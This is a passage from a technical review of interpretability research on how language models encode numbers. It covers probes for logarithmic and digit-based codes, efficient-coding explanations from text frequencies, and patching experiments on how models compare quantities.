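Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why a model may not calculate with the magnitude that a probe can read from its hidden states. They asked Mistral to add 5,678 and 1,234. Mistral reads the first number digit by digit, and a probe can recover the whole number's value from the hidden state at the final 8. They then replaced that state with the one at the final 9 of 9,999. If Mistral had been adding the magnitude stored there, it would have answered 11,233. It answered 6,913, as if only the last digit had changed from 8 to 9. Swapping the state at the 5 likewise changed only the thousands digit.

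In another test, pushing Mistral's hidden states in six middle layers along the probe's logarithmic direction for the answer raised the answer in 73% of cases. Any increase counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model reads an accurate value from it.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for the digits themselves. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and trained a probe for each digit position. Each probe had to place a digit t at a point on a circle:

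(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Levy and Geva then rebuilt each number from its predicted digits. For numbers not used to train the probes, every digit was right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other number bases, accuracy stayed below about 20%. A probe that placed the whole value at one of 2,000 points on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

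This failure is weaker evidence against a magnitude scale than it seems, because Levy and Geva counted only the exact number as correct. A scale with an error of 2% would be off by 30 at 1,500, so it would fail their test almost every time while still indicating roughly how large the number is. Levy and Geva also acknowledge that a model may encode the same number in several redundant ways.

To test whether Llama used the digit circles, Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. Changing the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model behave as though it had read 325. The model produced the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, but about half of its answers were close. The same change along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore has some influence on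 what the model writes, but either the intervention was imprecise or the model also used other codes.

Llama's mistakes also fit a digit-by-digit representation better than a noisy logarithmic scale, which should make pairs such as 121 and 122 much harder to compare than 121 and 721. When Levy and Geva asked the model which of two numbers was larger, it got 6% of pairs wrong if they differed only in the units, 3% if they differed in the tens and 8% if they differed in the hundreds.

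A circle of ten digits is one case of a wider pattern, in which models represent numbers with waves that repeat at different intervals. A wave that repeats every ten numbers gives the units digit, while slower waves show roughly where the number lies. Together they can identify the number exactly, as the hands of a clock together give the time. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found such waves in the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 model families. The initial embeddings of numbers, the lists of values that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, had the same 63 strongest frequencies in every model compared.

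Štefánik and colleagues also built a probe out of waves and tested it on numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary sentences about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. It recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time at most layers of six models, but did worse in the first and last layers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the embeddings of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 deviate from the wave pattern.

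A wave probe can show that the hidden states contain exact values, but it does not measure how far apart the model places them. The probe assumes evenly spaced numbers and is scored only on whether it picks the right one. If the hidden states also contain a strong direction for logarithmic size, the probe can score highly without using it.

### Asking models how similar two numbers are

The methods so far require access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not provide for their closed models. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) instead used a method from psychology. They asked six models to rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar two numbers are, for all one million ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 999. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama-3.1.

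They compared the ratings with two measures of closeness. The first is how few characters have to change to turn one number into the other. The second, which they call log-linear, depends on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. Apart from a tiny adjustment that allows for zero, it amounts to the smaller number divided by the larger.

On average, the log-linear measure explained 61% of the variation in the ratings and resemblance between the digit strings explained 21%, each on its own. Together they explained 73%, or 57% when a plain linear difference replaced the logarithmic one. The balance varied between models. In Llama-3.1-70B, numerical closeness explained 78% and resemblance 11%, compared with 43% and 36% in GPT-4o.

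The wording of the prompt also changed the balance. Marjieh and colleagues used programming notation to mark the numbers as integers or as strings of text. Marking them as strings raised the share that resemblance explained to 31%, and marking them as integers lowered it to 16%. Inside Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to predict logarithmic distance also picked up some resemblance between digits.

Marjieh and colleagues showed that language models can choose the wrong quantity because its digits resemble those of the target. In one problem, a model had to pick the test tube with the concentration closer to 785 parts per million, and the options were 685 and 791. Over many such problems, Llama-3.1-8B picked the tube with the similar-looking number 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% of the time, and GPT-4o almost never. With five-digit numbers, the rates for the two Llama models rose to 47% and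 19%. Compression cannot explain these errors, because 791 is closer to 785 on both a logarithmic and a linear scale. Researchers who see a model choose badly between two quantities could therefore mistake a confusion of digits for an effect of compression.

Similarity ratings are also imperfect evidence of how a model stores numbers. They come at the end of the model's processing, so they depend partly on how it interprets "similar". A model could store numbers on a linear scale and still rate 1 and 2 as less alike than 101 and 102, because it has learned from text that people think of them that way.

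### How the findings fit together

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold several codes for a number at once. One direction can follow the number's logarithm while others carry its digits or waves. Distances over all the dimensions reflect whichever code makes the numbers differ most, while a probe picks out one kind of information even when other codes produce larger differences. This is how Cacioli could find mostly logarithmic distances in Llama-3-8B and Levy and Geva could read exact digits from the same model.

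Neither code alone could produce all the results. If the digit circles determined the distances, 100 would be closer to 900 than to 500, and Cacioli's logarithmic fit would be poor. A wave probe can distinguish 998 from 999 in ordinary sentences, which would be impossible if a noisy logarithmic scale were the only code.

A logarithmic code can also look linear in a narrow range, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. From 900 to 1,000, a logarithmic scale puts 950 at 51% of the way along, compared with 50% on a linear scale. From 1 to 1,000, it puts 500 at 90%. A linear probe that predicts the number itself, rather than its logarithm, would therefore do well from 900 to 1,000 even if the model's scale were perfectly logarithmic. Any smooth, monotonic code, meaning one that always rises with the number, would be enough in a range that narrow. The same probe would make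 large errors if it had to cover the whole range from 1 to 1,000 along a single direction.

A probe can also look successful just because its input has too many dimensions. Cacioli trained a linear probe on the 26 numbers, and it fitted their logarithms perfectly at every layer. But the probe had 4,096 weights, so it could have fitted almost any 26 values. Levy and Geva report success on numbers that their probes had not seen, which is much stronger evidence that a model encodes what the probe predicts.

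The studies differ more on where in the network the ordering is clearest. Cacioli found the most logarithmic distances in later layers, while Zhu and colleagues got their most accurate readings from the middle ones. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports that numbers are well ordered in shallow layers and become less ordered in two phases, a decline it links to processing context and predicting the next token. These results do not directly conflict, because the studies used different prompts and measures of order, but they make it risky to draw conclusions about a whole model from the layer where the ordering is clearest.

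There is good evidence that small open models compress bare numbers in their hidden states, but they may still retain the exact numbers.

### From bare numbers to "3 million people"

Most of this work uses bare numbers, often no larger than 1,000 or 2,000, while moral questions are more likely to contain phrases like "3 million people" or "40,000 deaths a year".

There is less evidence on longer numbers. Zhu and colleagues probed numbers of up to ten digits. Štefánik and colleagues put values between 1,000 and 10^18 into BBC news text and used a probe to try to read the whole number from its last token in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Such models split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits. The probe recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped quickly beyond three tokens, or about a billion, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The earlier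 digits may still be available at their own tokens, even if the probe cannot recover them from the last one.

Context can change the scale a model uses. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yang and colleagues asked 12 models, including open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, to rate the similarity of values from 1525 to 2524. When they presented the values as numbers, distance on a logarithmic scale best predicted most models' ratings. When they presented the values as years, the larger models used the present as a reference point, rating years as more similar the further they were from about 2025. A model could likewise have a special scale for deaths or money, which tests that use numbers without context would miss.

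The logarithmic pattern for durations and lengths may also come partly from the order of the units, since seconds, minutes, hours and days are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli's models represented two equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", less similarly than two different durations in the same unit, so they grouped durations more by how they were written than by how long they were. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not do so.

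AlQuabeh and colleagues came closest to testing counts of people. They asked two Llama models for the populations of cities and countries and examined the hidden state at the question mark. Even along a direction fitted to the correct populations, the ordering score was only 0.62 to 0.63, too low to infer much about the spacing. However, the models had to recall the populations instead of reading them from the prompt. Hidden states can also contain the size of a number the model has yet to write. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), probes recovered both the order of magnitude and a more precise estimate of a model's next number in a time series. Similar probes might help with questions that ask a model to name a number of lives or a sum of money.

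Most researchers probe the last digit of a number, but in the phrase "3 million people" that would measure only the size of 3. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state at "3" cannot reflect the word "million" that follows. Researchers would have to probe "million" or a later word, and check whether the model puts the phrase in the same place as "3,000,000 people". The results of Yuchi and colleagues give some reason to think it might. Their probes transferred poorly from one notation to another, but a single probe trained on ordinary and scientific notation could read both accurately.

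## Why learning from text could compress the number scale

Base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, already space numbers logarithmically, though developers do not intend this. The compression may arise because text mentions small numbers far more often than large ones, and training devotes more of a model's capacity to common inputs. This idea comes from efficient coding, a neuroscience theory of how a system should allocate limited capacity. The theory explains why people and animals detect small changes more easily in common stimuli than in rare ones.

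### Dividing up a limited scale

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, worked out how a fixed number of neurons with a fixed average firing rate can carry the most information. The density of neurons tuned to each stimulus should be proportional to how often that stimulus occurs. The smallest difference the neurons can detect near a stimulus is then inversely proportional to how often it occurs.

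A small example shows where the proportionality comes from. Suppose that 80% of the numbers in a text are below 100, and that a scale of length 1 has to cover these and the larger ones. Doubling the room for a range doubles how many values a reader of the scale can tell apart there. That adds one bit of information each time a number from the range comes up, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the room. The best division maximises

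0.8 × log x + 0.2 × log(1 − x)

where x is the room for numbers below 100. With natural logarithms, an even split scores −0.69, and giving the small numbers 95% of the room scores −0.64. The maximum is −0.50, at x = 0.8, where the room for small numbers equals their share of the text.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, apply the same argument to every number separately. Let φ(n) be the position of the number n on the scale and p(n) its frequency. If the noise is the same everywhere on the scale, the best slope at n is

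φ′(n) = c × p(n)

where c is a constant. If frequency falls as 1/n, the slope is proportional to 1/n, and adding up the slopes gives a logarithm:

φ(n) = c × log n + constant

There are ten times as many numbers between 10 and 100 as between 1 and 10, but each appears in text a tenth as often on average. The two ranges therefore appear equally often and take up equal space in the model's representation of numbers.

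Wu and colleagues describe this as an idealised prediction that real models only partly follow. The derivation assumes a single line that rises steadily with the number. In the 17 open models they examined, some neurons' activity rose or fell steadily as the number increased, but other neurons responded most to a particular number.

### What the frequencies in text predict

To find out whether number frequencies in text do fall as 1/n, Cacioli counted the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The 6,046,515 mentions roughly followed a power law:

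p(n) ∝ 1 / n^0.773

Cacioli considers 0.773 close enough to 1 and does not work out what scale it implies. If the slope of the scale is proportional to n^−0.773, the position of n is proportional to n^0.227, apart from a constant, so the scale is a power scale with a Stevens exponent of 0.227. The step from 1 to 10 then has length 10^0.227 − 1, or 0.69, and the step from 100 to 1,000 has length 1,000^0.227 − 100^0.227, or 1.95, which is 2.8 times as long. The table gives this ratio for other frequency exponents.

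| Frequency exponent | Resulting scale | Step from 100 to 1,000, relative to the step from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all numbers equally common) | Linear | 100 |
| 0.5 | Stevens exponent 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.773 (OpenWebText) | Stevens exponent 0.227 | 2.8 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 1 |
| 1.5 | Stevens exponent −0.5 | 0.1 |

Cacioli writes that any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression. That range is too wide under the proportional rule, because the ratio of the two steps changes a hundredfold across it. The predicted ratio of 2.8 is much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one, so the theory gets the broad pattern right, but the models are more compressed than it predicts. Cacioli's fits gave a Stevens exponent of about 0.01, compared with the predicted 0.227. On the scaling index that AlQuabeh and colleagues used, 0.227 corresponds to 1.69,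 and all six of their models scored lower, between 0.54 and 1.33.

The mismatch may mean that OpenWebText is a poor guide to what the models read. Meta and Mistral have not published their training text, and the exponent depends heavily on what one counts. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) reports that the frequency of the English number words from 1 to 99 in Google Books falls with an exponent of 2.05, and that numerals have a very similar profile. With that exponent, the proportional rule would make the step from 10 to 100 about one eleventh of the step from 1 to 10, which is far more compressed than a logarithmic scale. Some mixture of sources could produce an exponent of 1, but without the training text this is only a guess.

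A single exponent also misses much of the detail in how often numbers appear. Cacioli found that leading digits in OpenWebText came within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1. A smooth curve with an exponent of 0.773 would give about 26%. The real frequencies depart from the curve, perhaps because round numbers such as 10 and 100 are so common. Pajot and colleagues found clear peaks in frequency at multiples of 5 and 10. If a number's room on the scale depends on its frequency, the scale should stretch around those numbers. Cacioli's test set is poorly suited to detecting this because almost all its numbers above 10 are round.

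Alternatively, the proportional rule may be wrong for language models. It follows from maximising information, and other goals lead to other rules. According to *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016), neurons that minimise the average squared discrimination threshold should have a density proportional to the square root of frequency. This square-root rule predicted the tuning of real neurons less well, and for numbers it would widen the gap. The OpenWebText exponent would then give a Stevens exponent of 0.61 and a step ratio of 17. A logarithmic scale would require room to grow with these frequencies to the power of 1.3, which favours common numbers even more than the proportional rule does.

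Cacioli offers two opposing explanations for the extra compression. One is that networks don't have the brain's energy limits, and the other is that they have to fit numbers into a hidden state crowded with other information. Some of the extra compression may also come from the measurement, since distances between hidden states can overstate it.

### Comparing models trained on different text

If number frequencies shape the scale, models trained on text with relatively more large numbers should have less compressed scales. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this on nine base models trained on four corpora whose contents are documented. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in each corpus and fitted a power law to the counts. They then projected each model's hidden states for numbers onto a line and calculated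 a scaling index, much as AlQuabeh and colleagues did.

Models trained on corpora with flatter number frequencies had less compressed number lines, as efficient coding predicts. This is better evidence than Cacioli's count, which compares one corpus with models that all have nearly the same geometry. The sample is still small, because models trained on the same corpus share a frequency exponent, so the nine models provide only four values of the supposed cause. Corpora also differ in other ways that could affect the number line, such as how much code or mathematics they contain. The range up to 10,000 also includes recent years, which often appear in text as dates rather than quantities.

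### Changing the numbers in the training data

An experiment could show whether number frequency causes the compression by training the same model on versions of a text that differ only in how often each number appears, then measuring the spacing of the numbers in the model's representations. No published study seems to have done this.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, came closest. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and altered the numbers in some versions of the text. In one version, they replaced every number with a random one, while keeping each number as common as before. In another, they swapped the numbers in one passage for those in a different passage, which cut the link between numbers and the words around them.

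They were studying the repeating waves in number embeddings, not compression. The waves survived every change, including random replacement. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs has them, so frequencies alone were enough to produce them. But the models differed in how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for the model trained on the original text, 29 after the swap, and about 0 after random replacement. Making the digit readable also required numbers to appear in meaningful contexts.

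The same might be true of compression. In the randomly altered text, numbers are unrelated to the words around them, so learning their sizes wouldn't help a model predict the text. If a model trained on this text still had a logarithmic number line, that would probably reflect how common the numbers are rather than how large. Fu and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could check this without training new ones. To test efficient coding itself, they would still need a model trained on text with different number frequencies.

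Researchers have changed how often numbers appear in a network's training data for other purposes. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) varied how often each answer appeared in arithmetic problems. *A Deep Neural Network for Finger Counting and Numerosity Estimation* (2019) used sets of one to nine objects and compared equal frequencies with frequencies that fall as 1/n², where n is the number of objects. Both papers measured accuracy rather than the distances between representations.

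Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues ran the causal test for vision in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (2022). They found that an image-recognition network was most sensitive to small changes in the hues most common in its training images. When they shifted every hue in the images by 90 degrees and trained the network again, its sensitivity shifted to match. They also trained networks on images tilted by 45 degrees. These networks became more sensitive to diagonal lines but kept some of their sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones because of how they were designed. Altering a language model's training text might likewise change its number scale only partly.

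### Limits in brains and in networks

A brain has a limited number of neurons, firing uses energy, and the same stimulus does not always produce the same response. Ganguli and Simoncelli's calculation includes these limits, which force a trade-off because neurons assigned to small numbers are not available for large ones.

The biological argument for compression does not carry over directly to language models. A model has a fixed number of dimensions, but a larger value in its hidden state takes no extra energy. It produces essentially the same hidden states each time it reads the same text. Probes show that it also has enough room to keep exact digits alongside a compressed scale, so it does not have to give up precision on large numbers to be precise about small ones.

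Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the limit comes from learning instead. They studied simple networks that only had to reproduce an image and could in principle do so perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors, first learned the features that varied most across the images. The network would become equally sensitive to all features only after unlimited training. Until then, it was more sensitive to the features that varied most, even though it had no noise and enough capacity.

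Something similar could happen with numbers. On the OpenWebText curve, the number 1 is about 200 times as common as a typical number near 1,000, so a model gets far more practice with it. But the same curve implies about 1,700 mentions of each number near 1,000 in Cacioli's sample alone, and developers train models on much more text. Lack of practice is therefore a more plausible explanation for compression among very large numbers than between 1 and 1,000. If lack of practice is the cause, the compression should weaken as training continues, which researchers could test on saved copies of a model from different stages of training.

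Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured noise as the variation in a number's hidden state across five sentences. Along the main direction of magnitude, noise fell as numbers grew, with an exponent of −0.19 in Llama and −0.21 in Mistral. Cacioli contrasts this with biological systems, in which noise grows in proportion to magnitude (an exponent of 1), but that benchmark suits a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, constant noise is enough to produce Weber's law, so the fair comparison is with an exponent of 0. Over all dimensions, and after removing the overall effect of each sentence, noise was nearly constant, with exponents between −0.005 and −0.009.

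How much a number's representation varied between sentences closely followed how common the number was in text (a rank correlation of about 0.84), so the variation is not random noise. Cacioli suggests that common numbers vary more because they appear in more kinds of context. The derivation of the logarithmic scale assumes fixed noise instead.

### Frequency, size and the people who wrote the text

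A model might also arrange numbers by how common they are, without representing their size at all. Zhou, Fu and colleagues state in *FoNE* that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect their frequency in text. If frequency follows a power law, its logarithm falls linearly with the logarithm of the number. A model that sorted numbers by the logarithm of their frequency would then appear to have a logarithmic number line.

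Cacioli's comparison with nouns counts against this for the later layers, since nouns of similar frequency were not arranged by how common they were. Round numbers would test this more directly. If 100 is more common in a corpus than 90, an arrangement by frequency would put 100 on the same side of 90 as the smaller numbers.

Pajot and colleagues argue that the frequencies of numbers in text reflect how people build numbers out of smaller ones by adding and multiplying. In all six languages they studied, 24 was more common than 26, and 36 more common than 34. The frequencies of the words "four" and "six" cannot explain both results, because the number ending in "four" is more common in the twenties and the one ending in "six" is more common in the thirties. They also cite earlier work by Dehaene and Jacques Mehler, who concluded that notation and the environment could not fully explain the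 frequencies, and that the human sense of number, including Weber's law, must play a part. If so, a language model's compressed scale could come partly from the compressed scale of the people who wrote its training text.

These counts combine every use of a number, from page numbers to prices, so they do not show how often 3 deaths or 3,000 deaths appear in a model's training text. If a model has a separate scale for deaths, how often each death toll appears would matter more than how often each number appears overall.

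## Whether models use the compressed scale to compare quantities

A model could learn a compressed number scale as a by-product of predicting text without using it to answer questions about quantity. Behavioural tests look for signs of the scale in the model's mistakes, and activation patching tests whether the model's answers depend on the represented magnitude.

The simplest test is to ask a model which of two numbers is larger. If the model relies on a noisy logarithmic scale, it should make more mistakes as their ratio approaches 1. But models may make too few mistakes to analyse. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was so confident when comparing two numbers directly that no effect of the distance between them could appear.

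Since 2023, some researchers have used the similarity of a model's hidden states as a substitute for human response times. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used this method in *The Representational Geometry of Number* and found human-like effects of distance and ratio for the numbers 1 to 9, in models ranging from BERT, released in 2018, to Qwen2.5-Math. But the method assumes that similar states are harder for a model to tell apart. It therefore only measures the geometry again and doesn't show whether the model uses that geometry to compare quantities.

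### Asking which quantity is larger

Cacioli made the comparison harder by writing the two quantities in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In each of the test's 1,500 pairs, the larger quantity was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller.

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | Ratio |
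| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 | Ratio |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | Not given | Absolute difference |

Cacioli points out that the values for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the intervals are too wide for this to mean much. Qwen's threshold could be anywhere from a 4% to a 153% difference. A Weber fraction describes Mistral poorly, because its accuracy did not follow the ratio.

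Even for Llama, noise on a logarithmic scale does not explain the mistakes well. Under a common definition, the Weber fraction is the difference at which 75% of answers are right. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would then get about 57% of pairs right when the quantities differ by 5%, and practically all of them when one is three times the other. Llama did better than this on close pairs, with 75% right at a 5% difference, but worse on distant ones, with only 89% right at a threefold difference. Perhaps it usually worked from the exact values but sometimes misread an expression like "three dozen", which would cause errors at any ratio. Qwen's answers also depended on the ratio, but it was nearly certain of most of them, which one would not expect if its representation of size were noisy.

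In a further task, a short passage introduced the quantities, and Llama answered 91% of questions correctly and Mistral 86%. In another, the models had to estimate which of two expressions was larger, such as "47% of 89" or "38% of 112". Llama scored 58% and Mistral 69%, and neither model's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two values.

Mistral scored only 50% on plain numerals such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral lacks a working readout for magnitude, but the wording of the question is a likelier cause. In the patching experiment, which used different prompts with plain numerals, both Llama and Mistral answered more than 97% of comparisons correctly.

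### Durations, distances and mixed units

Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, with 47% to 50% of answers correct, although their hidden states for these quantities also followed a logarithmic pattern. Cacioli presents this as the clearest case of a model not using a representation it has. However, the questions mixed units, so a model comparing "1 year" with "200 days" had to convert between them as well as judge their size, and both models represented durations partly by unit. Without a test in a single unit, a failure to convert units explains the results as well as a failure to compare sizes does.

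Other models do compare mixed units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart on a logarithmic scale and much less accurate when they were nearly equal. Five of the seven were base models, which weakens another of Cacioli's conclusions, that models learn to compare only through instruction tuning. Cacioli based that conclusion on a base model that scored 50% and could not follow the instructions.

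Sasaki and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy near equality has a different cause from Weber's law, although it looks similar. They measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other, and tried to predict that preference from several kinds of information. The table gives the share of the variation in preference that each kind explained for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on metric lengths. "Nearly equal" means the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

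| Information used to predict the preference | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two quantities | 69% | 2% |
| Size of each quantity in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Logarithmic differences between the numerals and between the units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The two crude cues in the last row worked best. They conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 cm has the larger numeral but 1.2 m has the larger unit. Such conflicts are unavoidable when nearly equal quantities have different units, since the smaller unit needs the larger numeral. A model that weighs these cues will therefore make most of its mistakes when the quantities are nearly equal, even if its sense of magnitude has no noise. Sasaki and colleagues also steered the answers better by changing the parts of the hidden state that carried the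 two cues than by changing the parts that represented each quantity in a common unit. They caution that other mechanisms remain possible.

"Three dozen" resembles a quantity with a unit, so conflicting cues could also have produced some of the effect Cacioli found. Conflicting cues might also affect comparisons between "3 million people" and "900 thousand people", which these studies did not test.

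### Shifting the magnitude direction

Cacioli's patching experiment had five steps:

1. Train a probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state. The probe's weights define a direction in the hidden state, along which the predicted magnitude rises.
2. Give the model 200 comparison questions.
3. While it processes each question, shift the hidden state at one layer along this direction, by four different amounts, and leave everything else in the state unchanged.
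4. Record how much the probability of the answer changes.
5. Repeat the procedure with ten random directions, to see how much any disturbance of the hidden state would change the answer.

The first experiment used plain numerals and failed its preregistered test because the models were so accurate that a shift could do little to change their answers. Cacioli then repeated the experiment with questions like the one about three dozen. At layer 5 of Llama's 32 layers, shifting the magnitude direction changed the answer's probability by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the 0.7 points for random directions. Larger shifts had larger effects. The difference from random directions suggests that the magnitude direction matters to the answer, but the model kept most of its 78.6% accuracy after the shift.

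At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry is clearest, the magnitude direction had only 1.22 times the effect of random directions. The paper's table lists the effect as 0.1 percentage points, but its text gives 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for random directions. The text is probably right, since 1.1 divided by 0.9 gives the ratio of 1.22 that appears in both places. If so, shifts at layer 23 did change the answers, but their direction hardly mattered.

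The contrast between layers is weaker in Mistral. The magnitude direction had 2.9 times the effect of random directions at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22, though the effect at layer 22 was only 0.1 points.

Cacioli suggests that early layers use magnitude to make the comparison, while late layers organise it for predicting later text. The null result at layer 23 has simpler explanations. Many other directions would have fitted the 26 numbers equally well, and the model might use one of those. Cacioli checked only that the probe's direction roughly agreed with the main direction of variation. The model might also read magnitude from a curved path or from several directions at once, and a shift along one straight line could miss both.

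The model may also have already compared the quantities by layer 23, in which case changing their magnitudes there would be too late to affect its answer. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found such a cut-off in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, when they asked models which of two famous people was born first. They shifted the hidden state at the second name along a direction fitted to birth years. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, this flipped answers far more often than a random shift did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers.

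### A direction that decides comparisons

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, provide much stronger evidence that a model uses a magnitude direction. They asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two two-digit numbers was larger and searched for the direction at layer 13 that most influenced the answer, whereas Cacioli had looked for the direction that best predicted the number.

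To test the direction, they ran the model on two questions, such as the maximum of 99 and 61 and the maximum of 12 and 61. During the second question, they replaced one component of the hidden state at 12 with the matching component from 99:

x′ = x + [u · (x₉₉ − x)] × u

Here x is the original hidden state at 12, x₉₉ is the state at 99, and u is the direction, with length 1. The swap changes only the part of x that lies along u. After the swap, the model answered that the maximum of 12 and 61 was 12. The swap made the model name the smaller number in 94% of 400 questions that Hindupur and colleagues had not used to find the direction.

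The model uses the magnitude only to decide which position holds the larger number, and then takes the digits from that position, so it did not answer 99. Hindupur and colleagues separated the two steps by swapping the whole hidden state at the last digit of the second number. When they put the state from 70 into a question about 55 and 33, the model answered 30. It chose the second position because 70 is larger than 55, then took the 3 from the prompt and the 0 from the swapped state.

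They also traced how the model makes the comparison. In layer 14, it copies the magnitude of the first number to the position of the second and adds the two together:

x = v₁ × f₁(y₁) + v₂ × f₂(y₂)

The model represents the numbers y₁ and y₂ along separate directions, v₁ and v₂, at positions given by the functions f₁ and f₂. The directions are almost at right angles, so both magnitudes can still be read from the sum of the two vectors. Individual neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a single signal that indicates which number is larger.

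Hindupur and colleagues draw a logarithmic curve through the positions, but do not test it against a straight line or another compressed curve. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 10 and 11 is about 4% of the distance from 10 to 99, while the gap between 98 and 99 is only 0.4%. Yet the model answered all 8,010 pairs of different two-digit numbers correctly, so if its scale is logarithmic, this does not reduce its accuracy in this range. Neurons that specialise in limited ranges could help, since they can respond to small differences without covering the whole scale.

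The swaps involved numbers at least 10 apart, so they do not show that the same direction determines how the model compares 98 with 99. They show that changing the direction is enough to change the answer, but not that the direction is necessary. For three-digit numbers, the swap worked 80% to 86% of the time. At the first number, the main direction of variation had too little influence on the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues searched for a better one. This matters for measuring compression because AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing along a main direction of that kind.

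### Hidden rankings and stated rankings

A model can also represent the correct result of a comparison but state the wrong answer. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions that mixed two notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained a probe to pick the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the question, and compared its accuracy with that of the models' answers after seeing one example. The last column gives the accuracy of the models' answers after further training on 8,000 such comparisons.

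| Model | Probe | Stated answer | Stated answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% |

The gap of 29 to 48 points between the probe and the stated answers exists partly because the probe was trained on 8,000 comparisons, while the model saw only one example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the order in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first, so it was copying the position of the answer. All the models compared two numerals perfectly when both were in the same notation, so they were able to compare numbers.

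The probes also suggest that models have finer information than an approximate scale provides. Yuchi and colleagues tried to tell which of two numbers was larger by comparing the magnitudes their probes had predicted for them. This was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. The probe that read the comparison directly did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. Those four models seem to compare numbers using more than the magnitudes a linear probe can recover.

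Larger models made fewer errors. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without written reasoning, got 94% right. It erred most often when the numbers were close, and even with up to five examples it scored only 75% to 85% on pairs within about 7% of each other.

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether better representations lead to better answers by training the models again with an added reward for hidden states from which the probe could read the result of the comparison. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 became slightly worse. Rewarding hidden states that encoded magnitude more accurately did not help, but the magnitude probes were already so accurate on these questions that they had little room to improve.

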